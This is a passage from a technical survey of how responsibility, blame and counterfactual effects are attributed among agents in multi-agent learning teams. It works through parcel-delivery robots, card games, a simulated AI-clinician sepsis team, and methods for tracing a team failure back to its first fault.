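over all actual causes A and their contingencies W. Here m is the number of agent i's actions in A, and the degree is 0 if the agent takes part in no cause. In the failed delivery, the scout's report is a complete cause with an empty contingency, so the scout's degree is 1/1 = 1. The same is true of the carrier. Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, and here they do nothing to separate the robot that gave a false report from the robot that believed it.

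Some evidence suggests that the measure matches human judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how people assign responsibility within groups more accurately than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each person's answer was from the correct one. These results concern how people judge one another, and an engineer may need something else from a diagnosis.

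#### Lower responsibility through readiness to err again

The example of the assassin with two chances shows a flaw in this formula. The early poisoning is the cause and the later restraint is the contingency, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who would only have used the first chance has a degree of 1. The formula therefore assigns half as much responsibility for the same act to an assassin who was ready to poison the water again.

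Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of the count. They also take account of every cause instead of only the one that gives the highest value. For cause-witness pairs c = 1, 2, and so on, agent i's degree is

Σ b_c (m_c/k_c) / Σ b_c, with k_c = |A_c| + |W_c| − w_c,

where w_c is the number of agent i's own actions in the contingency and the weights b_c say how much each pair counts. Both assassins now have a degree of 1.

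Different weights produce different methods. AC counts each distinct cause once. ACCS also distinguishes between the alternative actions that would have changed the outcome. ACW counts every contingency separately, and ACW-I weights each pair by how much it would have improved the result.

In the parcel task, the report and the move are the only causes, and each robot takes part in one. Each robot's degree is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 with any of these methods. These values look more like shares than the earlier values of 1, but they still don't distinguish the robots.

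### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of the four players starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, the players see a prize card and all choose one of their own cards at the same time. The team whose cards have the higher total wins the prize's value in points, and the team with more points after N rounds wins the game.

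The players used simple rules instead of trained networks. One agent tried to match the value of the prize. Its teammate generally played its highest card for valuable prizes and its lowest card for the others. The two opponents chose at random from cards that suited the score. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers examined 50 games that the agents had failed to win. They searched for causes and contingencies with at most four actions in total.

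Even a small failure can have many causes. In one five-round game, the prizes appeared in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, every player matched every prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. Under the new definition, the draw had 19 cause-witness pairs. For example, the prize-matching agent could have won the game for its team by playing a 1 or a 2 in the first round instead of a 5. The team would have lost the most valuable prize but finished one point ahead.

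The choice of weights also affected the comparison between the agents in this game. Methods that took more detail into account shifted more responsibility from the prize-matching agent to its teammate. The game does not determine which weights are correct.

In six-round games, the two agents took 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, the Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more actions that fail the eligibility condition, and the but-for test included three or more. The Halpern-Pearl definition also typically produced at least four causes that break the minimality condition, in games that mostly had 13 or more causes. The but-for test always satisfies minimality because its third condition requires it.

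The largest change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting these violations was between 50% and 112%, depending on the attribution method. These figures add both agents' changes in the most affected game, so they show the largest effect of the choice of definition, not the typical one. Removing the causes that break minimality changed Chockler and Halpern's measure in only one of the 250 games.

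The experiment is good evidence that the definitions often give different results when agents react to one another. It cannot show which definition is right, because the new one satisfies both properties by design. The argument for those properties depends on accepting the intuitions about the assassin and the bodyguard.

### Blame and what an agent could have known

Both robots caused the failed delivery, but only the scout had seen which door was open. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes this into account. It is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before it acted:

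blame = Σ P(M, u) · dr(M, u).

Here M is a possible causal model, u is a possible set of noise values, and dr is the degree of responsibility that the action would have in that situation.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

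After hearing "left", the carrier has a 0.9 chance of finding the left door open, in which case there is no failure and its degree of responsibility is 0. In the remaining 0.1 of cases, going left causes the failure and its degree of responsibility is 1. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The scout knows that the right door is open. If it can also predict that the carrier will follow its report, it is certain that saying "left" will cause a failure, so its degree of blame is 1.

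It may seem unfair to blame the carrier at all, since no other move would have been better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a measure that compares the action with its alternatives. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, they compute

δ = max(0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′)),

where P(φ | a) is the probability that doing a leads to φ. They then reduce δ if the alternative is costly:

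blameworthiness = δ · [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N.

The cost of an action is c, and N is a number larger than any cost. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative action. The cost term covers cases such as a bystander who could have saved someone only by dying. If a correct report cost the scout 2 units more than a wrong one and N were 10, the scout's blameworthiness would be 0.8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the choice of N is partly subjective.

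With equal costs, the measures give these results for the failed delivery:

| | Scout says "left" | Carrier goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame | 1 | 0.1 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 1 | 0 |

The carrier's blameworthiness is 0 because every alternative was more likely to fail. This agrees with the earlier finding that its decision was justified.

Naumov (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, reaches a similar verdict without using degrees. On this account, an agent is to blame only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. The carrier could have saved the delivery by going right, but it had no way of knowing that, so it is not to blame.

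All of these calculations need probabilities that represent what the agent believed. A trained network has no explicit list of beliefs, and even for people the actual beliefs may be the wrong ones to use. Chockler and Halpern consider a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects, which were well documented but unknown to the doctor. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 under the beliefs the doctor had and high under the beliefs the doctor should have had. For the robots, the table uses probabilities calculated from each robot's observations and its teammate's policy. This standard is reasonable, but it is the investigator's and does not describe anything found inside the networks.

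A random policy also complicates the scout's result. If we judge the policy instead of the single report and compare it with a policy that always names the open door, the chance of failure differs by only 0.1. An engineer deciding whether to replace the scout would want this lower figure.

### Blame for a group

Judging agents one at a time can leave nobody to blame for a collective failure. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish. No fisherman could have made much difference alone, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had raised a similar objection to their own definition.

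Friedenberg and Halpern first assign blame to the group. They compare what happened with what its members could have arranged together, such as fines for overfishing, and discount the difference according to how hard that would have been to arrange. A group of fishermen is very blameworthy if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them speak the same language.

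They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, with the blameworthiness of each possible subgroup in place of the team's return. This is the only division that is efficient, is symmetric, and never gives less blame to an agent that adds more to the blame of every subgroup.

One of their examples is a committee of seven people, which needs four votes to pass a bill. Five vote no, and the bill fails. Any group of n members could have put social pressure on everyone at a cost of 100n, raising each person's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. The results depend on what the member under judgement believed:

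| Member's vote and beliefs | Group's blameworthiness | Member's own |
|---|---|---|
| Voted no; thought each other member had a 60% chance of voting yes; changing own vote would have cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Same, but changing own vote would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Same as the first row, but pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Same as the first row, but a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
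| Same as the first row, but voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When pressure is less effective, the group is less to blame but the member is slightly more to blame, because the member's vote matters more when the group has fewer good options. Even the member who voted yes receives some blame for not trying to persuade the others.

Suppose that improving a policy costs nothing and that the parcel team is judged before the episode begins. A perfect scout would reduce the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0, while no change to the carrier alone would reduce it. The group's blameworthiness is therefore 0.1, all of which goes to the scout. The contribution scores, however, attributed half of the loss from the scout's errors to the carrier.

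The result is different for the speaker and listener that Lowe and colleagues found stuck with a constant message. Neither could do much better by changing alone, so almost all of the blame belongs to the pair, and the Shapley value splits it equally. But the two trained networks have fixed weights, so they can't adopt a new code without being retrained. The cost of coordinating is therefore the designers' cost of retraining them.

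Some philosophers would refuse to divide a group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper's comparison of a group to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not from fixed amounts that each one adds. On this view, the members' individual blame need not add up to the group's. Naumov's account also assigns blame to coalitions without dividing it. At least 91 fishermen would have to hold back to guarantee that fewer than ten overfish, so no smaller coalition could be to blame for the loss of the fish.

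It is also unclear whose beliefs should represent a group. Friedenberg and Halpern allow using one member's beliefs or the beliefs that society considers reasonable, and the committee example shows how much this choice can change the result. Their definition covers only one action per agent, so it does not yet apply to teams that act over many steps.

### Searching for causes efficiently

Finding every cause of a failure can take a lot of computation because several actions may have to change together. Suppose two agents take ten actions each and have four alternatives to every action. There are about 1.3 million ways to change up to four of the actions and about 95 trillion ways to change any number of them. An investigator must also check smaller sets of actions to confirm that a cause is minimal.

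Alechina and colleagues show that checking for causes is easier when completing a task can never make the goal harder to reach, as is true of many team plans. The check then takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If each task also depends on only one combination of earlier tasks, computing degrees of responsibility takes polynomial time too. With learned teams, there is seldom a guarantee that completing a task won't make the goal harder to reach. Even in Goofspiel, a team could lose the game by playing a high card in the first round.

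Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, developed a search method called RA-MCTS. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many paths through a tree of choices and spends more time on those that have worked well. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a time step, an agent and an alternative action for that agent.
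2. Either stop or add another change at a later time step.
3. Simulate the episode with these changes and the original noise.
4. Score the result by the degree of responsibility it implies for each agent and by how close the team came to success.
5. Use the scores to choose which changes to try next.

At each branching point, the method picks the option v with the highest value of

Q(v)/n(v) + 2√(ln n / n(v)),

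where Q(v) is the option's total score, n(v) is the number of times the search has tried it, and n is the number of visits to the branching point. The first part favours options with good scores, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried. In the experiments, half of the score came from how close the team was to winning. The other half came from one agent's degree of responsibility, with a different agent's degree used in each round of the search.

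The method also prunes a branch of the search tree once a set of changes prevents the failure, because adding more changes to that set cannot produce a minimal cause. If it later finds that a set it scored was not minimal, it removes that set's scores from the rest of the tree.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested RA-MCTS on team Goofspiel and two other card games, Euchre and Spades. They used 50 lost games for each game size and ran the search ten times on each. As in the 2022 experiment, the agents followed hand-written rules and the search covered causes and contingencies of up to four actions. When the noise was known, RA-MCTS needed far fewer simulated steps than an exhaustive search:

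| Game | Most steps RA-MCTS needed for the exact answer | Steps an exhaustive search can take for one game |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre, 10 rounds | 420,000 | more than 10 billion |
| Spades, 10 rounds | 350,000 | more than 6.2 billion |

The researchers could not compute the exact answer for larger games, so they created failures with partly known causes. They altered five randomly chosen decisions by each agent and looked for games that the agents would have won with their usual policies but lost with the altered decisions. Searching only the altered decisions gave a lower bound on each agent's responsibility. RA-MCTS reached these bounds in every run except in 13-round Goofspiel, where it did so in 96% of runs.

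The results were less accurate when the researchers hid the noise. RA-MCTS then had to infer ten plausible sets of noise values from the record of the game and average the agents' responsibility over them. In the largest games for which the exact answer was known, its error was at most 0.25 in more than 75% of runs. An error of that size could reverse the ranking of two agents with similar responsibility. More computation would not necessarily help, because the record may not contain enough information to determine what would have happened.

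The search could in principle work on trained networks, since it needs only a simulator and the agents' policies. Each simulated step would take longer because every agent's network would have to compute its action. The investigator would also still have to decide when two states of a network's memory count as the same.

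## Effects of an action that pass through other agents

The scout's report and the carrier's move were both actual causes of the failed delivery. The carrier's move took the parcel directly to the closed door, while the scout's report affected the delivery only because the carrier acted on it.

This difference is easy to miss in a larger team. Suppose a medical AI recommends a treatment, a clinician lets it go ahead, and the patient dies. A replay shows that the patient would have lived if the AI had recommended a different treatment. That treatment may have been better for the patient, or it may have been so unsuitable that the clinician would have overruled it and given a third. An engineer who knows only that the patient would have lived might retrain the AI to recommend the unsuitable treatment.

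### Total and agent-specific effects

The total counterfactual effect is the change in an episode's outcome if one action had been different:

TCFE = E[Yₐ | τ] − τ(Y).

Here τ is the recorded episode, τ(Y) is its actual outcome, and Yₐ is the outcome if the agent had taken action a instead. E is the average over all noise values that fit the record. If a delivery counts as 1 and a failure as 0, changing either the scout's report or the carrier's move has a total effect of 1.

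In 2024, Triantafyllou and colleagues introduced the agent-specific effect, which measures how much a different action would change the outcome through the reactions of chosen agents alone. Its calculation uses three worlds with the same noise.

| World | Action under study | Later actions | In the failed delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Original | As they happened | Scout says "left", carrier goes left, parcel fails |
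| Alternative | New | Everyone reacts freely | Scout says "right", carrier goes right, parcel arrives |
| Mixed | Original | Chosen agents act as in the alternative world, all others as in the recorded one | Scout says "left", carrier goes right, parcel arrives |

The agent-specific effect is the average outcome in the mixed world minus the recorded outcome. For the scout's report, the effect through the carrier is 1 − 0 = 1, so the whole effect of the report passes through the carrier. For the carrier's own move, the effect through other agents is 0, because nobody acts after it. In practice, the carrier would never go right after hearing "left", but the calculation requires this combination to separate the effect of the carrier's reaction from any other effects of the report.

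The training method *MAGIC* (2026) also replaces one agent's action and compares the results, but it measures the change in the teammates' future states rather than in the outcome. If a different report sent the carrier down another corridor to the same door, the effect on the carrier could be large while the agent-specific effect on the delivery was 0.

### Why path-specific effects are not enough

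Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, had already shown how to separate the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. One of his examples is a firm that considers bluffing a competitor into believing it has made a certain decision. The firm doesn't make the decision, but the competitor reacts as though it had. The result of the bluff is the natural indirect effect,

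NIE = E[Y(x\*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x\*)],

where x is making the decision, x\* is not making it, and Z is the competitor's reaction. A path-specific effect generalises this idea to any set of arrows in a causal graph. The chosen arrows carry the values that follow from the new action, and the others carry the values from the original one.

If the AI makes one recommendation and the clinician responds once, the path-specific effect through the clinician equals the agent-specific effect. With a second round of treatment, the two effects can differ. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's recommendations but take over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different first recommendation could change the patient's condition and so lead the clinician to take over. If we switch off the arrow from the first recommendation to the patient's next condition, this influence disappears, and the path-specific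 effect is always 0.

Switching that arrow back on can make the path-specific effect positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI, because the effect then includes the benefit of the new treatment itself. The agent-specific effect is sensible in both cases. The clinician who takes over in a crisis does so in the mixed world whenever the new recommendation would have led to a crisis. The clinician who never overrides acts the same way in every world, so the agent-specific effect is 0. A path-specific effect cannot reproduce this calculation in general because it combines only two worlds.

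The mixed world also makes the effect hard to estimate. The clinician must respond to the condition that the new treatment would have produced, while the patient's health must develop from the condition that the original treatment produced. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls a variable that must take two values like this a recanting witness. No real patient can be in both conditions at once, and Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the average agent-specific effect is ambiguous if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) notes that estimating an effect with a recanting witness generally requires stronger assumptions about how the data arose.

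### Estimating the effect for one episode

Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by assuming noise monotonicity, under which better or worse luck always moves a variable in the same direction along a chosen ranking. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a set of noise values that fits the recorded episode.
2. Replay the episode with the new action, and record what the chosen agents do afterwards.
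3. Replay it with the original action. Force the chosen agents to take their actions from step 2, and force all the others to take their recorded actions.
4. Note the outcome.

They repeated this with 100 sets of noise values for each effect. The average outcome minus the recorded outcome is an unbiased estimate of the effect if the model has the right probabilities and rankings.

The researchers' simulation of six agents on a graph showed that the ranking matters. They tested 854 alternative actions from 500 failed episodes. Each action would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75, and the researchers estimated its effect through each of the 31 possible groups of the other five agents. The correct ranking of moves was up, down, straight.

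Ranking an agent's actions incorrectly can cause a large error in the estimated effect. Suppose an agent was equally likely to go up, down or straight, and it went down when the team needed it to go straight. If a teammate had acted differently, the agent would have been equally likely to go down or straight. The correct ranking places down between up and straight, so the agent's random draw was in the middle third of the range. Half of that third would lead straight after the teammate's different action, so the effect through this agent is 0.5. With the ranking down, up, straight, the draw was in the lowest third, all of which would still lead down, so the estimated effect is 0.

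Errors in the agents' policies affected the estimates less. Each agent moved at random between 5% and 30% of the time, and the estimates remained fairly accurate when these rates were off by up to 5 percentage points.

Single-agent experiments by Lally and colleagues in 2026 also show the danger of relying on one causal model. In Frozen Lake, a simple grid game, they planned better actions for recorded episodes and scored each plan under the worst compatible model. Plans based on the Gumbel-max model averaged −4.8, while plans designed to work under every compatible model averaged 34.6. Reporting a range of agent-specific effects would avoid having to choose a ranking, but their method does not yet cover teams.

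### An AI and a clinician treating sepsis

Triantafyllou and colleagues applied their method to a two-agent version of the sepsis simulator that Oberst and Sontag used. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A clinician then accepts the recommendation or gives a different treatment. The team succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. A trust parameter between 0 and 1 controls how readily the clinician accepts the AI's recommendations.

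The clinician is also a program, and neither agent is a deep network. Both policies come from policy iteration, an algorithm that uses known transition probabilities to fill a table with an action for every state. To make the agents disagree, the researchers computed the AI's policy from altered probabilities that made antibiotics more effective and vasopressors less effective than they really were. The AI therefore recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would.

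For each trust level, they took 100 episodes in which the patient died and tried every alternative action by either agent. They kept the 9,197 alternatives that would have raised the chance of avoiding the death by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives in this group had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. In these cases, the clinician's changed behaviour would probably have saved the patient even if the AI had kept its original recommendation.

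The average effect through the clinician fell as trust rose and reached 0 at full trust. The definition should give 0 there, because a clinician who never overrides the AI acts the same way in all three worlds. The path-specific measure was still positive at full trust. The effect of the clinician's actions through the AI grew with trust.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the effects could reveal how much a clinician trusts an AI. Counting how often the clinician overrides the AI would be a simpler way to measure trust. The effects are more useful for deciding what to repair. If a better recommendation would have worked mainly by making the clinician intervene, the engineers should look at when the clinician intervenes as well as the AI's choice of treatment.

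Nobody knows the correct rankings for this simulator, so the analysis was repeated with five other randomly chosen sets. The trends were similar. This supports the averages but does not show that the estimate for any one patient is reliable.

### Splitting the total effect

An action's effect through the agents' later actions and its effect through the environment may not add up to its total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only if the patient has taken aspirin. Suppose aspirin alone does nothing and the two together cure the patient. Then the drug's direct effect (the drug without aspirin) and its indirect effect (aspirin without the drug) are both 0, while its total effect is 1.

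Pearl solves this by measuring one of the effects in reverse. If we start with both drugs and take away the treatment but leave the aspirin, the outcome changes by −1. The total effect is the indirect effect minus this reverse direct effect: 0 − (−1) = 1.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* applies the same idea to teams. Let M be the average outcome in the mixed world when all agents, including the one whose action is under study, later behave as they would have after the new action. Then

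TCFE = (M − τ(Y)) − (M − E[Yₐ | τ]).

The first bracket is the effect through the agents. The second is the reverse effect through the states, which is the effect of changing the new action back to the original while keeping everyone's later actions as they are. M cancels out, so the formula always holds.

| | Scout says "right" instead | Carrier goes right instead |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
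| Effect through later actions | 1 | 0 |
| Reverse effect through states | 0 | −1 |

The paper analyzes a failed sepsis treatment in which the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had given vasopressors instead of ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. If the treatment at step 10 had stayed the same but the agents had later acted as they would have after the switch to vasopressors, the probability would have been about 0.374. The effect through the agents is therefore 0.374, or 45.6% of the total effect. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, is the negative of the reverse effect through the patient's states.

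These percentages depend on which effect the researchers choose to measure in reverse. They reversed the effect through the states, but could equally have reversed the effect through the agents instead. Any benefit that requires both the new treatment and the new later actions counts towards the reversed effect. In Pearl's example, the entire cure counts towards whichever effect is reversed.

#### Shares for the agents

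The effect through the agents can be divided further with the Shapley formula, using each group's agent-specific effect in place of the team's return. For the AI and the clinician, the AI's share is

φ(AI) = ½ [ASE(AI) + ASE(both) − ASE(clinician)].

The clinician's share is the rest of ASE(both). In the example, the AI's share is about 0.217 and the clinician's is about 0.157.

A larger test covered 600 failed episodes and 8,728 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.8. The separate effects through the AI and the clinician did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares add up to it by definition. As trust rose, the clinician's share fell to 0 and the AI's share grew to cover the whole effect through the agents.

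These shares can overlook an agent that only passes on information. For example, suppose a third robot sees the open door and tells the scout, which tells the carrier. If the third robot had sent a different message, the scout would have sent a different report and the carrier would have gone to the other door. Changing only the scout's report has no effect, because the calculation keeps the carrier's recorded move. Changing only the carrier's move produces the whole effect. The carrier gets the whole share and the scout gets 0, although the message could not have reached the carrier without the scout.

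#### Shares for the states

To divide the reverse effect among states, the paper uses intrinsic causal contributions. Let D be the difference between the outcomes of the mixed and alternative worlds for a given set of noise values. The method goes through the states in order and measures how much the variance of D falls once we also know the noise in state k and in the actions taken there. The score of state k is

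ψₖ = (fall in variance at k / total variance of D) × reverse effect.

In the example, nearly all of the score goes to the patient's state at step 13. If we knew what that state would have been after the new treatment, we could predict the reverse effect almost exactly. Across 437 other actions, the method usually gave high scores to only a few states.

The scores show where chance made the effect uncertain, which may not be where the effect was largest. If the new treatment were certain to improve the patient's condition at step 11, that step would get no score, even if everything afterwards depended on the improvement. In the parcel task, D has no variance, so the method cannot divide the effect among states.

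### A language-model planner with two trained actors

In the paper's second environment, two actors carry coloured objects through a grid. Each actor's policy is a neural network trained with a form of Q-learning. A Llama 2 language model is the planner and tells the actors what to pick up and where to take it. A pink object is worth 180 points at the matching destination, and a green one is worth 150. Some coloured cells impose random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour.

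In the recorded episode, both actors picked up and delivered pink objects, for a total reward of 183.2. The researchers then made the second actor disobey the planner and pick up a green object. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green destination. In one simulated continuation, the total reward was 199.0, an increase of 15.8.

This modest gain is the sum of two large, opposing effects. On the green route, the second actor incurred penalties of 10, 15, 15 and 15. With the same luck but a pink object, it would have incurred 40, 50, 50 and 50, a total of 135 more. The paper's method changes only these penalties when it calculates the mixed world, which gives a reward of 64.0. The effect through the agents is 64.0 − 183.2 = −119.2, and the effect through the states is +135.

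Reversing the effect through the agents instead changes the signs of both contributions, because a green object helps on the green route and hurts on the pink one. If the second actor had carried the green object along its original pink route, its four penalties would have risen from 25 to 70 each, so the forward effect through the states is −180. The reversed effect through the agents must then contribute +195.8 to reach the same total. Reporting only one version could therefore mislead readers about whether the agents' reactions helped.

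The Shapley method assigns the whole effect that passes through the agents to the second actor. The first actor's share is 0 because it did not react. The planner did react, but its share is also 0 because its instructions cannot change the environment directly. This is a problem with how the method treats agents that pass on information, because the second actor might not have taken the green route without the planner's new instruction.

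Only the four states in which the second actor crosses coloured cells have scores above 0. The scores decrease along the route, which the researchers attribute to decreasing uncertainty about the penalties. Carrying the green object saves an average of 30 points in each of these cells, so the size of the saving does not explain the decrease, apart from a small effect of discounting later rewards.

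In another experiment, the researchers instead changed the planner's instruction to tell the second actor to pick up the green object. The total effect was the same, but all of it now passed through the second actor and none through the states. Like the scout's report, the planner's instruction changes nothing unless another agent acts on it.

The estimates in both experiments agreed with exact calculations to within their standard errors. The method can therefore work with trained networks and a language model when the simulator's causal model is known. However, both experiments start from the same recorded episode in a small grid, and only the penalties are random.

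Larger teams would also require more computation. The language model already took more than 90% of the time spent simulating each alternative episode. To save time, the paper suggests sampling the groups in the Shapley calculation and scoring consecutive states in blocks.

### Should the clinician carry 73.5% of the blame?

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* suggests using its results to assign blame. In the sepsis example, the clinician might be expected to predict how a treatment would affect the patient but not how the AI would respond, especially if the clinician had never worked with that version. The AI's responses account for 26.5% of the total effect, so the paper proposes assigning the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10.

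It seems right to reduce the clinician's blame for effects that were impossible to foresee. The 73.5% figure is much harder to defend, because it is a share of an effect calculated with hindsight. The 0.82 comes from noise values that fit an episode in which the treatment failed, and the clinician could not have known those values at step 10. The measure of blameworthiness that Friedenberg and Halpern build on depends on what the agent believed before acting. If the clinician reasonably expected a 60% chance of success with ventilation and 70% with vasopressors, at equal cost, the blameworthiness would be 0.1. If ventilation had seemed at least as good, it would be 0.

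The calculation also treats foresight as all or nothing. The clinician gets no blame for the AI's responses but full blame for the effect of the clinician's own later actions, about 19% of the total. Those later actions include accepting or rejecting the AI's next recommendations, so a clinician who cannot predict the AI cannot fully predict their own later actions either. A clinician with some experience of the AI might foresee part of its behaviour. If the hospital had trained the clinician to anticipate the AI's responses, not knowing them would be a poor excuse, like a doctor's ignorance of a drug's well-documented side effects.

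Other standards don't use these percentages. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) assigns blame only by how much agents' policies reduce the team's performance, but it acknowledges that a rule-based approach could give more blame to a driver who breaks a traffic law, even when another driver deserves more by that measure. Similarly, if a hospital rule required vasopressors at step 10, the clinician broke it regardless of how the AI would have responded.

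An investigator should not automatically blame the AI for the remaining 26.5% either. That share measures how much the AI's later responses would have helped if the clinician had chosen vasopressors. The AI never had the chance to make those responses, so it did not make a mistake by omitting them. To blame the AI, an investigator would have to examine what it did, including its recommendation of ventilation at step 10.

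## Locating the first fault in a reinforcement learning team

Both robots' actions caused the failed delivery, but an engineer who wanted to repair the team would start with the scout, because its report was wrong. The carrier did what its designers intended. To distinguish the robots in this way, the engineer needs a standard for how each should have behaved, as well as a list of causes.

### Faults, failures and anomalies

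Engineers of dependable computer systems have long distinguished between failures, errors and faults. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and many errors never lead to failures.

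In the parcel team, the failure is that the parcel doesn't arrive, the error is the wrong word in the message, and the fault is whatever gives that word a probability of 0.1 in the scout's policy. The fault is dormant in 9 episodes out of 10. A broader definition of "fault" is convenient for learned teams, covering any departure from a stated standard by an agent or by the agents' joint behaviour, because an investigator may be able to observe only a single wrong action.

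The standard can come from several places.

| Standard | Scout says "left" when the right door is open | Carrier goes left after hearing "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: name the open door; go to the door named | Fault | No fault |
| Reference policy: take the best action given one's own observations | Fault | No fault |
| Normal behaviour: do what one usually does after the same observation | Unusual, but expected 1 time in 10 | Normal |

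A specification can itself be wrong, and Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that describes its function badly. A reference policy is hard to obtain for a large task. Normal behaviour is the easiest standard to measure, but a faulty agent can meet it. A scout that always named the closed door would behave normally in every failed episode. An anomaly, meaning a departure from normal behaviour, can also be harmless. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) points out that an agent in a team can look different even though its policy is the same, because the other agents shape its behaviour.

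### Two robots in a corridor

Some faults can't be attributed to a single agent. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor just wide enough for them to pass. Each follows the rule "if something blocks the way, step to the other side". Both start on the north side, so both step south, find the way still blocked, and step north again. They repeat this until time runs out.

Either robot could have ended this by staying where it was while the other moved, so each robot's move is a but-for cause of the failure. But if both had stayed, they would still have blocked each other. Giving both robots the same patch, such as waiting one step before moving, would fix nothing. One robot has to behave differently from the other, and the failure doesn't determine which one should change.

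Neither robot breaks a reasonable standard for a single robot, because its rule gets it past a parked cart or a waiting robot. Together, they break the standard that two robots should get past each other when they meet. Unlike the speaker and listener stuck with a constant message, either robot could solve the problem by changing alone, so that ability doesn't identify one of them as faulty. The designers could create an individual standard by requiring every robot to keep to its right, and a robot that stepped to its left would then be at fault.

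The corridor example also exposes a problem with a natural definition of the first fault, the earliest action whose correction would have prevented the failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses this definition for teams of language models in which exactly one agent acts at each step. When two robots move at once, both actions can fit the definition. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead divides the attribution among all the agents' earlier actions, which would avoid an arbitrary choice between the robots.

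### Tracing a failure back to one agent

Shefin and colleagues developed a method for failures that begin with one agent, and they call that agent Patient-0. The method flags the agent whose policy becomes unstable first, then uses the critic to check whether a teammate caused the instability.

To test agent i's stability, the method takes the action a\* that the policy makes most likely after the observation oᵢ and computes

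Jᵢ(oᵢ) = −log πᵢ(a\* | oᵢ),

which is close to 0 when the policy strongly favours a\*. It then adds a small change η to the observation, keeps a\* fixed, and measures how far J departs from a straight-line prediction:

Lᵢ(η) = Jᵢ(oᵢ + η) − [Jᵢ(oᵢ) + ∇Jᵢ(oᵢ)ᵀη] ≈ ½ ηᵀ∇²Jᵢ(oᵢ)η.

This difference is the remainder of a Taylor expansion, and it depends mainly on the curvature ∇²J. In a simple policy with two actions, whose log-odds change linearly with the observation, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the favoured action, so it is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. The test therefore responds when a slight change in the observation could change the agent's action. Shefin and colleagues record the normal range of each agent's remainder in episodes without faults and flag an agent when its remainder falls well outside that range.

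The tracing stage uses each agent's central critic, Qᵢ. With −Qᵢ as a cost, the method computes how agent j's action affects agent i:

gᵢⱼ = −∂Qᵢ/∂aⱼ, Hᵢⱼ = −∂²Qᵢ/∂aⱼ², Dᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼᵀHᵢⱼgᵢⱼ.

The length of g measures the strength of the influence, and D measures the curvature in the direction in which the cost changes fastest. If D is positive, a growing deviation in that direction raises the cost at an accelerating rate. If D is negative, the effect levels off. The search then runs as follows:

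1. Start from the flagged agent i and look back over the steps before its detection at time t₁.
2. Score each teammate j by I(j→i) = Σₜ ω(t₁ − t) · 1[Dᵢⱼᵗ > 0] · |Lⱼᵗ − E(Lⱼ)|, where ω gives recent steps more weight and E(Lⱼ) is agent j's normal level.
3. Move to the teammate with the highest score and repeat.
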